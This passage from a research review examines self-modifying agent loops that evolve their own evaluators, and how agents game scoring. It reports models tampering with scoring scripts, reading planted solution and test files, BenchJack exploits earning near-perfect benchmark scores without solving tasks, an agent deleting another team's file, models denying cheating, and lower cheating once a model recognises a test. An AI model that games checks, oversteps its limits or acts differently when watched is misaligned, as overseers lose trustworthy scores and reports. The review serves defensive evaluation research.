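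*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a system with little outside protection against this, since it uses no human labels, outside reward model or stronger teacher. It trains a model together with a generator of marking criteria. The generator earns a reward when its criteria lead a small judge to rank two answers correctly, but both answers come from the model being trained. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz warns of a related problem in systems that search documents and answer questions. Developers build into these systems the same kind of judge that leaderboards use to rank them, so the systems drift towards whatever the judge recognises. Agreement with an old set of human verdicts then becomes weaker and weaker evidence that the judge is reliable.

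Several recent systems therefore let the evaluator change but test each new version on a ground-truth anchor, a set of examples whose correct verdicts are known.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) combines DGM-Hyperagents with the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each entry in its archive is a workspace containing an agent that does the task, an evaluator, and a meta-agent that can edit both. With Mender as the task agent and a code reviewer as the evaluator, the loop would run like this:

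1. It freezes a copy of the current reviewer until the next checkpoint. The period between two changes of reviewer is called an epoch.
2. During the epoch, it creates new workspaces and tests existing ones, choosing parents by their clades' results. The frozen reviewer marks each Mender's patches, alongside ordinary tests if there are any. Each workspace's own reviewer judges examples from the anchor.
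3. At the checkpoint, it compares the frozen reviewer with the reviewers in the archive, using only their results on the anchor. The best one takes over, and a tie leaves the old one in place.
4. If the reviewer changes, the loop deletes every score that depended on the old one and recalculates the clades' results. Test results and anchor results stay.

The comparison in step 3 uses a low percentile of each reviewer's estimated accuracy, so a new reviewer is less likely to win because of a few lucky results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final ranking of agents also uses a low percentile.

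Step 4 is necessary because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable. If the old reviewer passed 60% of one version's patches and a stricter one passed 40% of another's, the second version may be better. In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings of versions before and after a change of reviewer had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new reviewer had hardly any influence.

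Deleting scores means the loop has to measure old versions again, but only when the search returns to them. To limit the work, checkpoints come at powers of two, so each gap is twice as long as the last. Over the main experiments' 12,288 evaluations, the checkpoints would require reprocessing at most about 16,000 stored results, compared with at most about 750,000 if there were a checkpoint every 100 evaluations.

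### Results on coding, papers and proofs

The baseline is DGM-Hyperagents with the same search method but a fixed evaluator. The table shows how many tokens each search used before it produced the agent tested.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Tokens | RQGM | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, held-out programming tasks passed | 75.0% | 429 million | 82.1% | 587 million |
| Papers accepted, average of four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 42.5 million | 38.8% | 44.6 million |
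| Papers accepted, best writer found | – | – | 40.5% | 221.8 million |
| Proofs, average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 21.5 million | 3.73 | 37.9 million |
| Proofs, best prover found | – | – | 4.33 | 88.0 million |

The RQGM's coder beat the baseline's by so few tasks that any of its leads could be luck. Iacob and colleagues held out only 28 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. With GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, the RQGM's coder solved 23 of them and the baseline's solved 21. At high effort, the lead shrank to one task. On Polyglot, with 166 held-out tasks and the older GPT-5.5, the RQGM scored 71.7% and the baseline 69.9%, a difference of three tasks.

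The code reviewer probably contributed little to the DeepSWE result. The loop replaced the reviewer three times before the winning coder appeared, each time with one that did better on the anchor. Yet every reviewer accepted over 80% of the patches that failed the benchmark's tests, except the last one in the run, which came after the winning coder. The earlier reviewers' verdicts therefore gave the search almost no information. If the lead is real, it may come from edits to the coder itself, such as a checklist of required behaviour.

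The last reviewer was more useful but very strict. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, while its predecessors accepted 85%. It also accepted only 47% of the passing patches, while its predecessors accepted 89%.

The gain in paper writing is much larger than chance would explain. One of the four reviewers on the panel was the RQGM's own, but without it the averages would still be 42.0% for the RQGM's writer and 25.7% for the baseline's, at similar cost. No human read the papers, so it is unclear whether the writers became better at science or at the kind of prose that AI reviewers like.

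In proof writing, the grader that evolved alongside the RQGM's best prover seems to have drifted. It was one of three AI graders that marked each prover's answers to 20 olympiad problems. It gave full marks to 12 of the best prover's proofs, while the two outside graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. For the baseline, a hand-built prover and the RQGM's cheaper prover, all three graders gave full marks equally often. Excluding the co-evolved grader lowers the best prover's average from 4.33 to 4.03, just below the hand-built prover's 4.08.

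A possible innocent explanation is that the RQGM's grader identified correct arguments that the other graders missed. It matched human marks better than they did on a separate set of proofs. Human marks for the disputed proofs would show whether this explanation is right.

Testing versions accounts for most of the cost, and used 65% to 69% of the tokens in the three searches with GPT-5.5. For paper reviewing, running every agent except the meta-agent on a cheaper model cut the search cost about 13-fold and kept accuracy nearly the same.

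### Reviewers that favour AI-written papers

The paper-writing anchor is a set of human-written papers and the decisions they received. A reviewer can do well on these papers and still be too lenient with AI-written ones. The reviewer from the baseline search judged 88% of held-out human papers correctly, but it accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones.

Iacob and colleagues therefore added a second test. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the old one accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score is

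$$Q=\tfrac12 p_+ +\tfrac14 p_- +\tfrac14 r$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are its accuracy on human papers that deserved acceptance and rejection, and $r$ is the share of the pool it rejects. Rejecting everything earns 0.5, the same as accepting everything, so indiscriminate strictness doesn't pay.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the RQGM's writers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for an earlier reviewer from the same search. Iacob and colleagues call the reviewer equally stringent on both kinds of paper. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and nobody measured their quality. Every AI-written paper in the pool counts as a mistake by the old reviewer, even if it deserved to pass.

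### Metrics built from small detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolve a metric that people can read, made up of small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. For Mender, one detector might look for code that silences errors and another for deleted tests.

The search looks for a combination whose metric agrees with known verdicts on ten reference items and fits the consensus on unlabelled outputs. An audit also compares the metric with an anchor held out from the search.

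Ten items alone would be far too few. If each has a yes-or-no verdict, a metric that gives random verdicts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such metrics would have a 62% chance of finding at least one that matches all ten.

Their full system, Double Ratchet, evolves the metric together with the agent's skills, which are stored instructions for doing tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on short programs, database queries and written reports. On held-out tasks, it achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved using the true answers or, where there were none, the best available rubric. Without the anchor's safeguards, the metric collapsed into a detector that checked nothing useful.

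The skills also evolved to exploit the rubric for reports, despite the anchor's safeguards. This went undetected until an independent judge outside the loop found it, and adding one detector repaired the metric. Afterwards, another judge preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

### Fresh human verdicts in VeriFine

*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) collects new verdicts from people when the judge falls behind the model being trained. The system trains the weights of a model that drives a car and explains its decisions, but its method of updating the judge would also work for scaffolds. The judge is a language model with a written rubric, with criteria such as whether the proposed action is safe and whether the explanation matches what the cameras show. A small copy of the judge scores the model during training because it is about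 300 times faster.

When progress stalls, or when the judge's scores rise without a matching rise in scores from a separate, fixed evaluator, the system selects cases that are hard to judge. Experts score them, and an agent rewrites the rubric to agree better with the experts. The system accepts a new rubric only if agreement improves on the new cases without getting much worse on the old ones. If the agent can't improve the rubric further, it returns the disputed cases to the experts, who may correct the rubric or change their own scores. *APTER* (2026) handles disagreements in a similar way. Its experts decide whether the answer, the judge, the rubric for that question or the general criteria were at fault, and the criteria change only between training runs.

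The first rubric used 433 cases, mostly ordinary driving. On separate cases of that kind, the small judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores. After training, the driving model made new kinds of mistakes in harder situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane. On those, the correlation was 0.07, so the judge was nearly useless. Another 179 cases raised that correlation to 0.74.

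Better judges also produced better driving models. With randomly chosen training data, models trained with the three successive judges scored 58.7, 65.3 and 68.5 on the fixed evaluator, compared with 60.6 before training. The model trained with the first judge also became worse at predicting the car's path, with its average error growing from 2.14 metres to 2.59. Yet the final version of the evolving judge rated that model slightly above the original.

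The fixed evaluator is less independent than it looks. It compares explanations with ones that people have checked, but it learned to do so from scores that language models gave using the rubric's criteria. A flaw in those criteria could therefore affect both judges. The predicted path can be checked without the rubric. In the full system, its average error fell only from 2.14 metres to 2.12, while the fixed evaluator's score rose from 60.6 to 71.6.

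### What the anchor has to contain

The anchor must be large enough to show which of two evaluators is more accurate. Suppose two reviewers of Mender's patches disagree on 15% of them, and one is right 5 percentage points more often. On 100 examples, about the size of the RQGM's anchors, the measured difference has a standard error of nearly 4 points. The anchor would need about 240 examples for the real difference to be twice the standard error.

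Adding more examples of the wrong kind doesn't help. Suppose Mender has started writing a new kind of bad patch that makes up 60% of its current work but 5% of the anchor.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about older kinds of patch | 90% | 85% |
| Right about the new kind | 50% | 85% |
| Right on the anchor | 88% | 85% |
| Right about Mender's current patches | 66% | 85% |

The loop would promote reviewer A, and selecting versions by A's verdicts could make the new kind of patch even more common. In VeriFine, the first judge failed on outputs that its first set of cases did not cover. The reviewers in the RQGM's DeepSWE run had a similar problem. Their scores on the anchor improved while they accepted nearly everything the coder wrote. The anchor contained patches by three other models, and the wrong patches in it were the closest to correct of those available.

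Drawing new anchor examples from the agent's latest work reduces this mismatch, but someone has to label them. For Mender, maintainers could judge 100 recent patches before each change of reviewer. The old examples should stay in the anchor so that a new reviewer still catches the faults that earlier ones caught.

A loop can also overfit its anchor, just as it can overfit any hidden test it uses repeatedly. The RQGM can change its reviewer only at a few checkpoints, but it uses the anchor much more often, because reviewers' results on the anchor also influence which workspaces become parents. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are exact, every new reviewer is better than the last on the anchor's examples. The proof doesn't cover other examples. They measured the final reviewers and graders on separate examples, as Zhou and colleagues did with labels from a second group of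 annotators. This makes the reported accuracies more trustworthy, but an overfitted reviewer could still have misdirected the search.

### Agreement with labels and resistance to gaming

An evaluator can agree with every label in an anchor and still be easy to exploit. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds automatic checks for agents that use desktop software, revises each check until it agrees with a reference verdict on about 15 tasks per application. Those tasks show whether a check misjudges ordinary attempts, but not whether an agent could find a wrong result that passes if it looked for one.

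The RQGM's pool of accepted papers is closer to a test of gaming, because the search selected the papers' writers for earning the reviewer's approval. But the pool contains only what those writers happened to produce. Neither Iacob and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues searched solely for bad work that a newly chosen evaluator would accept. A new reviewer can therefore take over with a flaw that no anchor example exposes, and the next epoch of selection will favour any version that exploits it.

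## Finding and closing exploits

Designers can look for flaws in an evaluator before selection favors agents that exploit them. But many exploits work only because the agent can access the scoring code or something that code relies on. Blocking that access usually takes less work than finding each exploit.

### Keeping scoring out of the agent's reach

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes a system with several barriers of this kind. The agent may rewrite any file in its scaffold, but a fixed program outside the scaffold calls the model, runs the commands and records everything. Node 114's trick of removing log markers would not work here, because the agent doesn't write the record. After each rewrite, the loop checks that the agent changed only the scaffold, stayed within a limit on new lines, and can still complete a task with a stand-in for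 the model. The agent solves tasks and rewrites its scaffold in separate sessions.

The evaluations add reference answers and grading tests to the environment only after the agent has finished. A script then scans the run records for suspicious behaviour, other agents review whatever it flags, and a confirmed case scores zero. The reviews confirmed no cheating, but they would not have caught any that the scan missed.

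The acceptance rule may matter as much as the barriers. A new version replaces the old one if it passes the checks, regardless of its score, so a rewrite that inflates scores is no more likely to be accepted. But the agent reads the scores and the graders' output before each rewrite, so it could still tailor its edits to them.

*RewardHackingAgents* tested two barriers separately. An agent edits a program that trains a machine-learning model, and a script in the same workspace computes the model's score. The first barrier computes the score with an untouched copy of that script kept outside the workspace. The second blocks access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried to defeat both barriers in 120 runs per setting with each of two language models. Ordinary agents, told only to improve the score, made 240 runs per setting with each model.

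| Protection | Scripted attacker changes the score | Scripted attacker reads test data | Ordinary agents change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Untouched copy of the scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each barrier completely stopped one problem and had no effect on the other. Ordinary agents never tried to read the test data. Their 50% tampering rate is hard to interpret because two agent designs supplied equal numbers of runs, so one design may have edited the scoring script every time and the other never. The language models were also small and old. The barrier results are more likely than these rates to hold for current agents, since editing the local script doesn't change a score computed elsewhere, whichever agent does it.

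Together, the two barriers added about 2% to the median running time when the agent changed nothing and roughly 25% to 31% with ordinary agents. The monitoring can miss files that the agent opens through a separate program.

Isolation cannot stop an exploit that is part of the submitted work. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) copied only the agent's expected output files into a fresh environment that held the tests, then spent up to 15 rounds finding and repairing the remaining exploits. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, acting as the attacker, passed 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without doing them.

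| | Original | After separation | After separation and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacker knows published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacker can read the scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation stopped most published exploits but hardly hindered an attacker that could read the scoring code. The row for that attacker may be the most relevant to a self-modifying loop, because the DGM's diagnosing model reads the benchmark's private tests before it proposes a change. The rates measure what an agent can do when it tries to cheat, so they are much higher than the rates to expect from agents doing ordinary work.

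### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The coding agent finds where the scoring code handles anything a tested agent controls, searches those places for eight known kinds of flaw, and builds a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a tested agent.

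BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Some benchmarks left the answers where an agent could find them, or ran the agent and the scoring code in the same environment. Others relied on output the agent could influence, ran code it supplied, or matched text too loosely. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw was enough for a near-perfect score.

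SWE-bench Verified was one of the nine benchmarks. Its tests run in the same container as the submitted patch, and the scoring code accepts the results without checking them. The DGM selected its agents on tasks from this benchmark, so a patch that falsified its own test results might have counted as a success there too. Zhang and colleagues' review found nothing malicious, but the benchmark offered little protection against such a patch.

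Access to the scoring code makes attacks much easier. When Zeng and colleagues had three models attack 1,860 terminal tasks without seeing that code, the models found exploits for 22% of them.

BenchJack can also alternate with a second coding agent that repairs the flaws BenchJack finds. The first round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, where three rounds brought it below 10%. It reached zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop software. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues blame basic design choices that code patches cannot undo, such as running the agent and the evaluator together.

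The experiments by Zeng and colleagues support that explanation. After all the repairs, attacks based on published exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time without separation, compared with 5.2% with it. Repeated attacks also mattered. On one task, the attacker found a new way past each repair, so the loop had to close several routes in turn. Opus 5 later failed in all three attempts against the resulting version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the researchers had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected beforehand.

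The zeros for WebArena and OSWorld mean that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, but a stronger attacker might still find one. Zeng and colleagues tested this by using a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for the attacks and repairs, then stronger models for the final attacks. With the scoring code visible, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% over the first two rounds, but only to 63.1% over the next 13. More rounds with the same weaker model would probably leave many exploits open.

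Repairs can also make an evaluator reject honest work. Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if a reviewing model approved it, known good solutions still passed, and a fresh agent could still solve the task. Without these checks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. A loop whose evaluator rejects honest work would select against versions of Mender that fix bugs in unexpected but correct ways.

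### Tests that fail correct work

Some audits look for tasks that are broken rather than exploitable. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. One task named the wrong data file. Another required molecules in chemical notation, but its scoring script checked for drug names.

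On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together identified 20 of the 24 problems that experts had found independently, while the best single model identified 13. The whole audit cost $14.38, but people had to sort its 383 findings. In under an hour, Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 findings that matched none of the experts' corrections. They judged 24 to be strong candidates for real defects, or five after removing duplicates. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to 168 benchmarks, with an auditor that can also run code.

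Defects like these mostly lower the scores of good agents, but they also reward gaming. If a test rejects every correct fix, an agent can pass only by gaming it, as in Vaid's experiments. An audit at this price could remove many defective tasks before a run that costs thousands of dollars.

### Planting exploits to measure gaming

Closing exploits doesn't show how often agents would use one that remains. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measures this by planting an exploit in each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The exploit is a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program records every time an agent opens one of these files, so no judge has to interpret the agent's behaviour. *EvilGenie* found that a language model judge already detects unambiguous gaming very well, so the monitor should help most in less obvious cases.

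Five models attempted every task with five different prompts, for 2,225 runs at a total cost of about $2,500. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | "Avoid any hacking vulnerability" | "Avoid any information leak" | "Don't open solution or test files" | "Don't read this folder" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
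| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

(The column headings paraphrase the prompts.)

The general warning in the second column is the most realistic, because designers can't name an exploit they don't know about. It roughly halved the rate for four models but didn't lower it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Naming the exploit worked much better but not perfectly. In one run with the strictest prompt, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could run the solution file as long as it didn't read it.

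The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, so an agent could take them for ordinary project material. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read a test file, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. The monitor counts this as gaming, although the agent hid nothing. The monitor also misses any exploit that doesn't involve the folder, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound.

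Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which are the tasks that remain after a loop solves the easy ones.

The same approach would work for Mender, with a monitored folder in some of its tasks and a record of how often each generation opens it. The loop should not use that record for selection, because it would then favour versions that avoid this particular folder, and the record would stop reflecting how Mender treats other exploits.

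### Models that cheat less often

Designers can also choose a language model that rarely looks for exploits. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, 6 December 2026). The article's figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that studies AI risks.

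The test measures the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios take place in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

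| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test.

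The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. But an average over 25 scenarios can hide a specific weakness. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would also score 0.8%. If that scenario resembled Mender's work, the average would be badly misleading.

Other tests give very different rates. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other gaming benchmarks. The models gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks on one, and at most 2% on *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 gamed the planted folder most often but had the lowest rate on the benchmark where gaming was common. A model's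 tendency to game therefore depends heavily on the kind of exploit available.

Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed. On a wider set of traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan rates them equally. Fable 5.2 also exploited a real benchmark task with flawed scoring. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that a low cheating rate on traps carries over to ordinary work.

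### Low rates over many generations

No published test shows whether a low cheating rate would last in a self-modifying loop. The rate depends on both the model and its scaffold, and the loop rewrites the scaffold. In the planted-folder experiment, a general one-sentence warning in the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to 15.9%. Mender could delete such a warning from its own prompt. If the warning had been preventing shortcuts that raise the score, the version without it would score higher, and the loop would favour that version.

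Even if each rewrite is unlikely to add an exploit, the chance of getting at least one can become substantial over a long run. Suppose a model that rewrites Mender's scaffold adds an exploit as often as it cheats in Gray Swan's test. Over 80 rewrites, the chance of at least one exploit is 47% at a rate of 0.8% per rewrite and 96% at a rate of 4.1%.

Whether an exploit spreads depends mostly on the evaluator. Suppose an exploit doubles a version's chance of becoming a parent, and each generation replaces the last. If the exploit starts in 8% of versions, it spreads to more than half of them in four generations. Starting from 0.8%, it takes seven, so using a model that cheats a tenth as often delays the spread by only three generations. If the evaluator penalizes the exploit instead, the exploit dies out from either starting point.

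This calculation leaves out what a model does with an exploit it inherits, which a low cheating rate on single tasks doesn't show. A model that rarely cheats might remove the exploit or build on it. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's exploit. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes somewhat closer to long-running work by linking tasks into chains. It found cheating rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models, but its chains involve no selection between versions.

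A direct experiment could test whether selecting parents by score increases gaming. Researchers would run the same self-modifying loop with a model that rarely cheats and with one that often does, using an evaluator with a known flaw. Half the runs would choose parents by score and half at random. Every ten generations, researchers would measure gaming on separate tasks with planted exploits. If gaming rose only in the runs that selected by score, selection would be the likely cause. If it rose in all of them, the rewrites alone would be enough to explain it.

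Such an experiment needs many runs because the rates are low. Reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate takes about 770 runs of each version. Roth and colleagues paid about $1.10 a run, and at that price measuring each version would cost roughly $860.
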